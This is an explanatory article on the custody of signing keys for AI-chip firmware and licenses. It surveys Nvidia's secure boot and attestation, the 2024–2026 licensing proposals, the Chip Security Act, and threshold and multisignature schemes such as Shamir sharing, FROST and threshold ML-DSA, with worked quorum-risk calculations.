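# Who holds the signing keys for AI chips: custody, compromise and control of firmware updates

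## What a signing key controls on an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most AI chips in large data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Like other modern processors, they can't do useful work until they load firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip. The maker can update the firmware after selling the chip. To keep anyone else from doing so, the maker signs each release with a private key, and the chip runs only releases whose signature it can verify.

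Researchers in AI governance have proposed that the signed code could also contain rules about how long a chip may run, where, or in how large a cluster, which the chip's owner could not remove. Anyone able to sign code for the chip would then have power over it, regardless of who paid for it or which country it is in. Custody of the signing key is the arrangement that determines who can sign.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

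A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and if the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Nvidia's boot process uses SHA-384, which produces 384-bit hashes.

A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a private key. In RSA, the scheme Nvidia uses for the firmware described below, the signer picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a second number, e. The signer uses the primes to compute a number d that reverses the effect of e. To sign a message, the signer hashes it, pads the hash to a standard length to get h, and publishes s = h^d mod n (the remainder when h^d is divided by n). Anyone can then compute s^e mod n and check whether the result equals h. The pair (n, e) is the public key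 and d is the private key. Security depends on the difficulty of recovering p and q from n, which is about 3,000 bits long in Nvidia's case.

The chip therefore needs only the public key to check firmware, and that key is not secret and cannot be used to sign anything. The private key stays with the signer, typically inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without releasing the key. An HSM makes the key hard to copy, but it offers much less protection against an employee who has permission to submit firmware for signing and submits the wrong firmware.

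A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Certificates form chains in which the key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next, starting with a root certificate that whoever checks the chain must already trust.

### One chip from power-on to first computation

Nvidia has published only part of the startup process for its H100, a "Hopper"-generation data-center GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the chip and its driver, the software that operates it from the host computer. The Linux kernel documentation describes the sequence from the driver's side in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

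In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never reset. The chip also contains a boot ROM, a small program that no update can alter. Together, the ROM and the stored key material form the root of trust. Every later check depends on the root of trust, but nothing on the chip verifies it.

When an Nvidia GPU powers on, a small security processor starts running from the boot ROM, independently of the host computer. The boot ROM first checks that the processor's own firmware has Nvidia's signature. On boards with a separate security controller made by Microchip, that controller checks the signature too. This process is called secure boot. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU executes only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

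The driver then sends the security processor a message containing the memory address of the next piece of firmware, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts this firmware, which authenticates and loads the resource manager, the firmware that runs the chip from then on. Both pieces usually come with Nvidia's driver releases, so a routine driver update can also be a firmware update.

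The public key arrives in the same message as the code it verifies, so an attacker could send forged firmware with a matching key. The check prevents this only if the chip compares the key with a value fixed in the silicon. The kernel documentation does not cover this step, but *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of attacks on AMD's server processors, describes AMD's version, in which the boot ROM contains hashes of the acceptable public keys.

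Old firmware with a known vulnerability keeps its valid signature. To block it, chips use an anti-rollback counter, a number that can only rise, and refuse any firmware older than the counter allows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes an Nvidia product brief that lists rollback protection and key revocation among the H100's features. The paper also points out that raising the counter is part of updating, so a single flawed release can stay exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never install the next one. Older GPUs have fewer of these protections. According to Nvidia, firmware authentication goes back to its Volta generation, but the on-die root of trust came only with Hopper.

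In ordinary use, the driver can now give the chip its first computation. If the customer turns on confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the machine's operator, there is another step called attestation, in which the chip signs a report for someone else to check. The chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign a report containing 64 records, each holding the hash of a component or setting. A verifier in the customer's virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root, using its own copy of the root in case the driver has been compromised. It checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the report with signed reference values, also from Nvidia. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in this mode programs run on the GPU only after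 attestation succeeds.

Each of these GPU checks relies on a key that Nvidia holds or has certified. The customer, the cloud company and the government hold none of the signing keys involved.

### Firmware, licenses and policy

Proposals for governing AI chips would add two kinds of signed message to the firmware updates that exist already.

A signing key can control an operating license, which lets a particular chip run for a set time or amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this license, which the chip itself reads, from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip. The paper cites Intel On Demand as a system already on the market, where customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip. It calls research on licensing for AI hardware "nascent".

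The other is the policy update, a signed change to the rules a chip enforces, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. The Linux kernel documentation describes a somewhat similar protocol for Nvidia's GPUs, which changes settings, including confidential computing and the links between GPUs, without replacing firmware. But the documentation doesn't mention a signature on these changes. A policy update would need one so that the machine's operator could not make the change alone.

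A license signer acts on one chip at a time, and much of its power comes from withholding licenses, because a chip that needs them will eventually run out. A policy signer can tighten or loosen the rules on a whole fleet at once, but only within the range of rules the firmware can enforce. A firmware signer can rewrite or delete the code that reads licenses and policies.

The harm from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. Petrie notes that someone who obtained a regulator's private key could produce licenses that chips would accept as authentic. Someone who obtained the manufacturer's key could make altered firmware look legitimate. An employee could also slip a backdoor into an official release without stealing the key.

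### Why the firmware signer comes first

A public key stored inside signed code is only as secure as the key that signed the code. Much of the argument over custody depends on this principle.

In Petrie's licensing design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware from tampering. This works well against the chip's owner but not against the manufacturer, who can replace the regulator's public key with a different one, sign the result and ship it as an update. Every chip that installs the update will then accept licenses from the new key and reject the regulator's, even if the regulator has kept its private key secure. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could do the same, and so could a state able to force the manufacturer to sign.

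Shipped products already nest keys in this way. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* reports that AMD's Zen 3 server processors verify the firmware for encrypting virtual machines with a public key embedded in another piece of AMD's signed firmware. On the earlier Zen 1 processors, a single key verified both pieces. The arrangement raises no question of authority because AMD controls both layers, but it would if a company held the outer key and a regulator held the inner one.

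O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This stops the manufacturer from replacing the key, but the manufacturer could still sign firmware that doesn't use it. Preventing that requires either putting the license check itself into unchangeable code or circuitry, or having the chip also require the regulator's signature on firmware. But nobody can patch a bug in unchangeable code, and if a thief gets the private half of a permanently fixed key, the chip will keep accepting signatures made with it.

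### Who could hold the key

There are five main candidates. Since the firmware key can override the other two, it is the one to keep in mind here:

- The chipmaker could change or remove any rule on every chip that takes its updates.
- One government could impose limits on chips in other countries, or exempt its own, without anyone else's agreement.
- Several parties holding the key jointly, through k-of-n signing (any k of n holders can sign together), could each do nothing alone except refuse, and a refusal blocks an update only if too few of the others are willing to sign.
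- An international body could set one rule for chips everywhere, including in member states that had opposed it.
- The owner could install any firmware at all, including firmware without the rules, so governance would depend on the owner's consent.

Different parties could also hold different keys. For instance, a regulator could hold the license key while the chipmaker holds the firmware key. Under the nesting principle, the chipmaker could then override the regulator, unless the hardware prevents it.

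### Whether such a key is in service

As of early December 2026, no public account describes an AI chip that needs a regulator's license or policy signature to run. Nvidia's firmware key is already in daily use, and it would become a governance key if the firmware it signs began to check for such a license or signature.

Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia monitoring service, is the closest thing in operation to a system that gives AI chips permission to run, but it only produces evidence of which chip is where. A program on the host computer streams data to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia says the service uses attestation to verify the integrity of the GPUs. In December 2025, when the service was still optional, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would make the service mandatory for cloud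 companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The service now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, uses its records in audits.

Legislation could change what a signing key controls, though probably not by creating a license key. Three chip-security bills could be included in this year's US defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition of this mechanism broad enough to cover software,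 firmware, hardware and on-site audits, and expected the final text in December. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, had earlier told Reuters about a stronger plan to keep chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

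The CAIS Action Fund says a software update would be enough to add location checks based on signal travel time. If those checks were part of its firmware, Nvidia would sign them with its existing key. The company's key would then serve a public purpose without any law specifying who should hold it.

No governance key is in service, so the evidence about custody is mostly indirect. Design papers show what a scheme would need, but not whether anyone could run it. Mathematical proofs can establish what splitting a key guarantees, given assumptions about how many holders are honest. Chipmakers' documentation gives their own account of how they sign firmware today. Reports of leaked and stolen keys document real failures, but only those that became public. Field measurements can show how long devices keep accepting a key after its maker has revoked it. Legal records show what states have demanded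 of companies that hold keys. Decades of public debate over phones, PCs and other devices bear on whether owners should hold the keys themselves.

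## What the proposals for AI chips say about who signs

Between January 2024 and August 2026, researchers published at least five papers describing AI chips that would need a signed license to run. Congress is considering a bill on chip tracking, and one of the bill's cosponsors wants to follow it with a licensing law. The papers cover the chip in detail, in one case down to the number of transistors, but most include only a sentence or two on who would hold the keys.

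### A license inside the manufacturer's firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The chip checks the license itself, without contacting a server. A license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the ID of one chip, a license ID and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in almost six days.

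After secure boot, the firmware runs four checks on the license:

- The chip ID must match, so an owner can't use one license on a thousand chips.
- The license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, so an owner can't use the same license twice.
- The allowance must be a sensible number (not negative, for example).
- The signature must verify under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

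If the license passes, the firmware records its ID in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and starts counting down the cycles.

The key holder would have little to do under this scheme. A million chips that each needed a license every six days would require about two signatures a second, and the regulator could sign in advance because it needs only the chip's ID. Petrie suggests that owners could email their chip IDs to the regulator. The private key could therefore stay on a machine with no network connection. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a fallback in which the chip generates a new random request at each boot and the regulator signs it immediately, so the key would always have to be online.

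Petrie doesn't name a regulator, but argues that it should probably not be a chipmaker, which would have a conflict of interest. For example, a chipmaker might want to avoid the bad publicity of denying a license. Chipmakers could still distribute licenses from their own servers once the regulator had signed them. Petrie suggests having several regulators and requiring all of them, or a fraction such as two thirds, to sign each license, in case one regulator's key leaks. If two of three regulators had to sign, a thief would need two keys, and one regulator couldn't block a license by refusing to sign.

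The quorum covers only licenses, though. The paper proposes no second signer for the firmware, so the manufacturer could still replace every regulator's public key by signing a firmware update on its own.

### Swapping a key and rotating it

O'Gara and colleagues instead put the license provider's public key in "unmodifiable memory". They attribute a similar arrangement to Petrie, but Petrie's paper puts the key in the firmware. Where the public key is stored determines what anyone can do if the matching private key is stolen.

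If a thief copies the regulator's private key in Petrie's design, the regulator can generate a new key pair, but it needs the manufacturer to ship firmware with the new public key and a higher anti-rollback counter. Law-abiding owners will install this firmware because the regulator will have stopped signing licenses with the old key. Anyone getting licenses from the thief has a good reason not to install it, and chips without the update will keep accepting licenses forged with the stolen key.

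With the key in unmodifiable memory, the regulator can't rotate it at all, though the manufacturer can still bypass it with new firmware.

Rotating a key and swapping it are the same operation on the chip. Anyone who can install a new public key after a theft can also install one that shuts out the regulator. A designer who wants recovery from theft therefore has to decide whom to trust with that power, and neither paper specifies who that should be. O'Gara and colleagues also refer to "secure, tamper-resistant memory", which is a weaker requirement because such memory can resist the owner and still accept changes from signed firmware, and the manufacturer then regains the power to swap the key. They call how to issue licenses primarily a policy question, and suggest research on systems in which several parties provide licenses together.

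*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current license. Owners could not keep using a chip if they skipped updates, so key rotation would be much more effective. The firmware signer would also become more powerful, because an owner who distrusted a new release could no longer stay on the old one. The report's summary lists "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" as the source of licenses, without choosing between the two.

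### Taking the check out of the firmware

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check into circuitry. The design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a minor but necessary function, such as routing data. A block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to an authorizer, usually through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit, then permits a set number of further operations. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

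Firmware could carry the messages in this design, but it couldn't control the result, since Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrusted. The manufacturer's firmware key therefore can't override the license key. The manufacturer could still add a bypass or wire in its own key when it designs the chip. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

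The drawback of a wired-in key is that nobody can replace it. Petrie suggests three precautions against theft: keeping the private key in HSMs, requiring a quorum of independent parties to use it, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Separate keys would confine a theft to one batch, but the chips in that batch would accept forged licenses for as long as they worked. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations, though each backup would also need to be guarded.

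Petrie also suggests adding blocks that rely on a secret shared with the authorizer, in case someone breaks the public-key algorithm. A thief with only the private key couldn't satisfy those blocks. But the authorizer would have to store secrets for every chip, and the factory that programmed them would have to be trustworthy.

The signing workload seems to me the most underrated problem here.

Petrie's estimate assumes a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. No committee could review individual requests at that rate, so the key would have to sit in automated systems that are always online. Those systems would sign for chips on an approved list, and the real decision would be which chips to list. Anyone who could edit the list could do much of what a key thief could. Petrie leaves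 the question of who authorizes outside the paper's scope, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

### A vote that ends in a signature

In *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a vote decides whether an AI agent gets a signed license. The agent might, for example, allocate resources on a city's power grid, and its computing budget depends on the people it affects. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency. The scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favors many small contributors over one large one. For example, five supporters giving 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector giving 36 produces 6² = 36, so the supporters win although they contributed only 20 in total. If the support and its margin over the objections are both large enough, the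 agent gets a signed license stating the model, its compute budget, a time window and a policy.

One proposal describes whoever holds the signing key as the governance authority, and calls key custody "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". It lists three possible holders: a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives, a minimum number of whom must sign.

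The paper's theorems cover the vote but do not constrain the key holder. Someone with the key could ignore a valid result or sign a license that nobody had voted for, and the chip could not detect either. The paper later says that deciding who may run, and at what scale, requires only a working limiter on the chip and proof that the voters are distinct people. This leaves out the key holder, so the paper's earlier statement about custody is the better guide. The limiter does help, because it enforces a maximum that no license can exceed, whoever signs it.

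### The Chip Security Act

The bill in Congress is about finding diverted chips and leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a version dated June 28, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an amendment to the House defense bill. That version does not mention cryptographic keys or signatures.

Under this version, the Commerce Secretary would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress. The options include on-site audits, statements from a US-headquartered company that it still controls its chips, and location checks through a "trusted landmark server". The text doesn't specify who would run the server. The CAIS Action Fund says companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, but the Secretary could also verify locations directly and keep a record of every covered chip and its user.

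In the location checks that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip itself does the signing. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key unique to that chip, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. The key only identifies the chip, so nobody could use it to stop the chip or change its rules.

The clause on kill switches states only that the bill doesn't direct the Secretary to require one, which is not a prohibition. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would also have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and could later make enhanced mechanisms mandatory. A license check might fit that description, though a chipmaker would have grounds to object because the bill focuses on detecting diversion.

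The Chip Security Act was not law as of early December 2026. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and negotiators were still working on the act in November. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the final defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays the news from Politico, does not list the bills.

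### Foster's plan for operating licenses

Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Something would have to verify the license before a chip could connect, so this proposal would come much closer to a governance key.

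The published accounts don't explain what the chip would connect to, so they leave open who would control the license check. If the chip checked the license itself, it would need a public key, and someone would hold the matching private key. If a cloud company or a network server checked the license, the chip might need no new key, and whoever ran the server would have control. Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) shows that they were discussing location requirements. He says they put nothing in writing.

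### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Firmware signer | License signer | Number of signatures | Answer to a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Not stated in summary | Manufacturer or regulator | Not stated in summary | Not stated in summary |
| Petrie, 2024 | Manufacturer | Regulator, probably not a chipmaker | One on firmware; one or more on licenses, perhaps two thirds of regulators | Several license signers |
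| O'Gara and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated for licensing | "License provider" | One; joint provision left to research | None given for licensing |
| Petrie, 2025 | Not stated; can't override the license check | Outside the paper's scope | A quorum of unstated size | Quorum, HSMs, separate keys for each batch |
| Chandra and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | Regulator, escrow agent or stakeholder representatives | One, or an unstated threshold | None given in the hardware design |
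| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Not stated | No operating license | None required | Not addressed |
| Foster's plan, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The biggest gap is in the firmware column, where only Petrie's 2024 paper identifies a signer. None of these licensing designs gives a regulator a veto over new firmware. The 2025 off-switch avoids the problem by using circuitry instead of firmware, but it would need new chips, which take years to design and longer to replace the old ones. A licensing scheme for chips already in data centers would have to run in firmware signed with the manufacturer's existing key.

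The proposals also say very little about how a quorum would work. Petrie's quorum is two thirds of the "approved regulators", but the paper doesn't say how many there would be, who would approve them, or how one could be removed.

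## Splitting a signing key among several holders

A chip can enforce a quorum like Petrie's with a multisignature. It stores several public keys and rejects any firmware or license signed with too few of the matching private keys. Alternatively, the holders can split a single private key so that any k of them can sign together. The chip then checks one ordinary signature, just as it would if the key were not split.

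### Shamir's scheme

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a number into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, and each holder gets its value at another point.

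Suppose five holders want any three of them to be able to recover the secret 11. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Whoever deals out the shares picks two random coefficients, say 4 and 3, to get

q(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17).

Holders 1 to 5 receive the shares q(1) = 1, q(2) = 14, q(3) = 16, q(4) = 7 and q(5) = 4. To combine their shares, the first three holders multiply them by the weights 3, −3 and 1, which depend only on which holders take part, and add the results. The sum is 3×1 − 3×14 + 1×16 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17.

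Holders 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret equals the third share minus 5. The third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is equally likely to be any of those numbers. No amount of computing power would help them narrow it down. Splitting a real key works the same way but uses a much larger prime, a little over 2^252 for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme.

Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive has a magnetic card with one share, and a signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. Shamir noted that the machine needs no protection against inspection, since it stores no secrets between uses. But the machine briefly holds the whole key, so someone who has tampered with it can save a copy and later sign without any cards. A server that rebuilt a firmware key for each release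 would have the same weakness.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature scheme lets the holders sign without putting the key together. The best-known example is FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures such as Ed25519. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol.

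Schnorr signatures use a public starting point B on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result (the discrete logarithm problem). The private key is a number s and the public key is P = s·B. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number r and computes R = r·B, the hash c = H(R, P, m), and z = r + c·s. The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can verify it by checking that z·B = R + c·P.

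The formula for z uses only multiplication and addition, so each holder can compute part of z. In the example above, holders 1, 2 and 3 would contribute 3c×1, −3c×14 and c×16, which add up to 11c. Each holder would also add their own random number to hide their share. The total is the same z that the full key would have produced.

FROST does this in two rounds:

1. Each participating holder i picks two secret random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and publishes dᵢ·B and eᵢ·B.
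2. A coordinator sends everyone the message and the list of published values. Each holder hashes these, along with the public key and the holder's own number, to get a binding factor ρᵢ. The holders compute R as the sum of all the dᵢ·B + ρᵢeᵢ·B, derive c from it, and reply with zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ its weight. The coordinator adds up the replies to get z.

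The binding factor ties each reply to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker running many signing sessions at once could combine replies from different sessions into a forgery. Holders must delete their random numbers after use, because reusing them can expose the key. The coordinator sees no secrets but can stall signing.

Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of the protocol, but an appendix describes a trusted dealer that creates the key, hands out the shares and then deletes its own copies. If the dealer secretly keeps a copy, no later check will reveal it.

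Distributed key generation lets the holders create a shared key without a dealer. For a 3-of-5 key, each holder picks a random polynomial of degree two and sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's assigned point. Each holder adds the values it receives to the value of its own polynomial at its own point, and the total is its share of the private key. No one computes the private key itself, which is the value at zero of the sum of all five polynomials. Holders also publish commitments to their coefficients so that the others can detect inconsistent values.

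Nvidia's current chips expect RSA signatures on firmware, so they couldn't check a FROST signature, but RSA keys can also be split. If the private exponent d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃, three holders can separately compute h^d₁, h^d₂ and h^d₃ mod n, where h is the padded hash of the firmware. The product mod n is h^d mod n, the normal signature. This simple version needs all three holders, while more elaborate ones allow any k of the holders to sign. Nvidia could therefore put its existing firmware key under joint control without changing its chips. However, the company already has the whole key, and outsiders couldn't verify that it had destroyed every copy.

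### What FROST's security proofs cover

FROST's main guarantee is that k − 1 corrupt holders, even with a corrupt coordinator, can't forge a signature. The proof assumes that the holders received their shares securely, that the hash function behaves like a random one, and that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Shamir's scheme keeps its secret without assuming that any computation is hard. With FROST, anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could derive the private key from the public key, without attacking any holder.

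The signing protocol by Connolly and colleagues doesn't guarantee a signature. If one participant sends a bad reply, the attempt fails, and the coordinator has to identify that participant and try again with someone else.

Earlier proofs also assumed that the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt in advance. An intelligence agency would more likely choose after watching some signings. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to such attackers. But the full result depends on the assumption that a newly defined mathematical problem is hard, according to *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents a modified FROST that avoids that assumption and still takes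 two rounds.

Removing the dealer weakens the security guarantees that can be proved. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) reports that FROST reaches the second-highest level on a scale of security definitions when a dealer generates the key, but only the baseline level when the holders generate it jointly. For a governance key, the dealer still seems the bigger worry, since a dealer who keeps the key can sign without the holders.

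### One split key or several separate keys

A multisignature adds little overhead to the chip if it uses elliptic curves. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so a 3-of-5 scheme needs 160 bytes of keys, 192 bytes of signatures and three signature checks. The chip could also store only a hash of the key list and receive the keys with each update. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the US government's post-quantum standards, are about 3.3 KB each, but three are still small next to a firmware release. The overhead matters more in Petrie's off-switch design, where thousands of tiny circuits on each chip would check licenses separately.

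The more important difference is that with a multisignature, the chip enforces the quorum, and anyone who can inspect the chip's design can read the rule. If the key is split instead, the chip can't distinguish a signature made by three cooperating holders from one made by a person who has the whole key.

A multisignature also shows which holders signed. A FROST signature looks like a single signer's, so the holders would have to keep separate records to show who took part. Some newer schemes try to fix this. In July 2026 Silence Laboratories announced an extension to its threshold ML-DSA protocol. According to *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026), the extension ties the signers' identities to the signature without changing the standard format.

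Changing holders can be easier with a split key than with a multisignature. The holders can create new shares of the same private key, so the public key stays the same and chips need no update. But the old shares still work together, so if three former holders of a 3-of-5 key kept theirs, they could sign for as long as chips accepted that public key. With a multisignature, the chip needs an update listing the new public keys, after which it will reject the old ones.

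Firmware needs few signatures and each one matters a lot, so a multisignature looks better if the designers can build it in from the start. Splitting the key makes more sense for existing chips that check only one signature.

### Threshold signatures in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not standardized a threshold signature scheme. In January 2026 it published its final call for submissions, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). NIST's project page lists the 60 preview papers that teams then submitted over three rounds. They cover FROST, at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA, hash-based signatures and many topics other than signing. Full submissions, including code and security proofs, were originally due on October 19, but NIST decided to wait until after the last preview talks that month to confirm the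 deadline. It expects to publish an initial report around 2027, which may or may not lead to a standard.

FROST may not be usable on its own for much longer. NIST plans to disallow signatures vulnerable to quantum computers by 2035, including RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, unless they are combined with a post-quantum scheme. That timetable may be too slow. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes, but said NIST's post-quantum standards were not among them. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A chip with only an RSA or elliptic-curve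 key fixed in its silicon could be an example.

An ML-DSA key is much harder to split than a Schnorr key. ML-DSA signatures must consist of small numbers, and the signer discards any attempt whose numbers are too large. Adding contributions from many holders makes the numbers larger. The holders must also jointly check whether an attempt has failed, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

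*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, solves this with multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see in full. The protocol works for any number of holders and needs as little as 150 KB of communication per holder for each signing attempt. It assumes that most holders are honest, which suits a 3-of-5 key but not a 5-of-5 key, where one honest holder should be enough to stop the other four. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues (2026), presents a scheme for up to six holders that needs at most 1 MB of communication per holder on average. *Quorus* describes an earlier version of that scheme as secure even with a dishonest majority. Both schemes produce signatures that standard ML-DSA software accepts, so a chipmaker could build in ordinary ML-DSA checking now and split the key later.

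In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the type of mathematical problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, calls the attack far from practical, but recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making them easy to replace. A chip that can check several keys could implement the first recommendation by requiring signatures from two unrelated schemes.

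### Choosing k

Raising k makes forgery harder and refusal easier. Suppose that over a year an attacker compromises each of five holders with probability 0.05, that each is unavailable when needed with probability 0.10, and that all these events are independent. Forgery is possible if at least k holders are compromised. For k = 3 the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

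Signing is blocked if more than 5 − k holders are unavailable.

| Signatures needed | Forgery possible | Signing blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.00046 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 |

A single holder would have a forgery risk of 0.05 and a blocking risk of 0.10, both higher than with a 3-of-5 scheme. A 1-of-5 scheme has a higher forgery risk than a single holder, and a 5-of-5 scheme has a higher blocking risk. Compromised holders can also refuse to sign, and counting them as unavailable raises the blocking risk for 3-of-5 to about 0.024.

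The right k depends on what the key signs. A delayed firmware release is usually tolerable, so 4-of-5 might be reasonable for a firmware key. But if chips stop working without fresh licenses, blocking the license key could shut down a data center. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can "paralyze the activities of the group". He also noted that important members could each hold several shares, which could give states unequal voting power.

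An attacker can collect shares over several years if they never change. If each holder has a 0.05 chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least three of the five have been compromised at some point in ten years is about 0.32. If the holders remove any intruders and replace all the shares every year, the ten-year risk is about 0.012. Shamir recommended frequent replacement for this reason.

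### When holders fail together

The figures above depend heavily on independence, which real holders are unlikely to have.

Suppose all five holders use the same signing software, with a 0.01 chance that an attacker finds a flaw that compromises all of them, and each holder's total risk of compromise is still 0.05. The forgery risk for 3-of-5 rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011. For 5-of-5 it rises from 0.0000003 to 0.01, so requiring two more signatures barely reduces the risk, while the chance of blocked signing is still 0.41. Using different software and HSMs would reduce it more. This is easier with a multisignature, because the holders don't have to run a joint protocol.

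A shared employer can be worse. If three of the five holders work for the chipmaker and will all sign when management tells them to, management can sign alone. If management's risks are 0.05 and 0.10, the whole scheme has the same risks, and the other two holders make no difference.

Holders that seem unrelated can be subject to the same government. Suppose two of the five are separate companies in one country, whose government can force both to sign, and that both are compromised together with probability 0.05. The forgery risk for 3-of-5 is then about 0.007, six times the risk if all five were independent. If three holders are in that country, its government controls the key and can also block every update by forbidding all three to sign.

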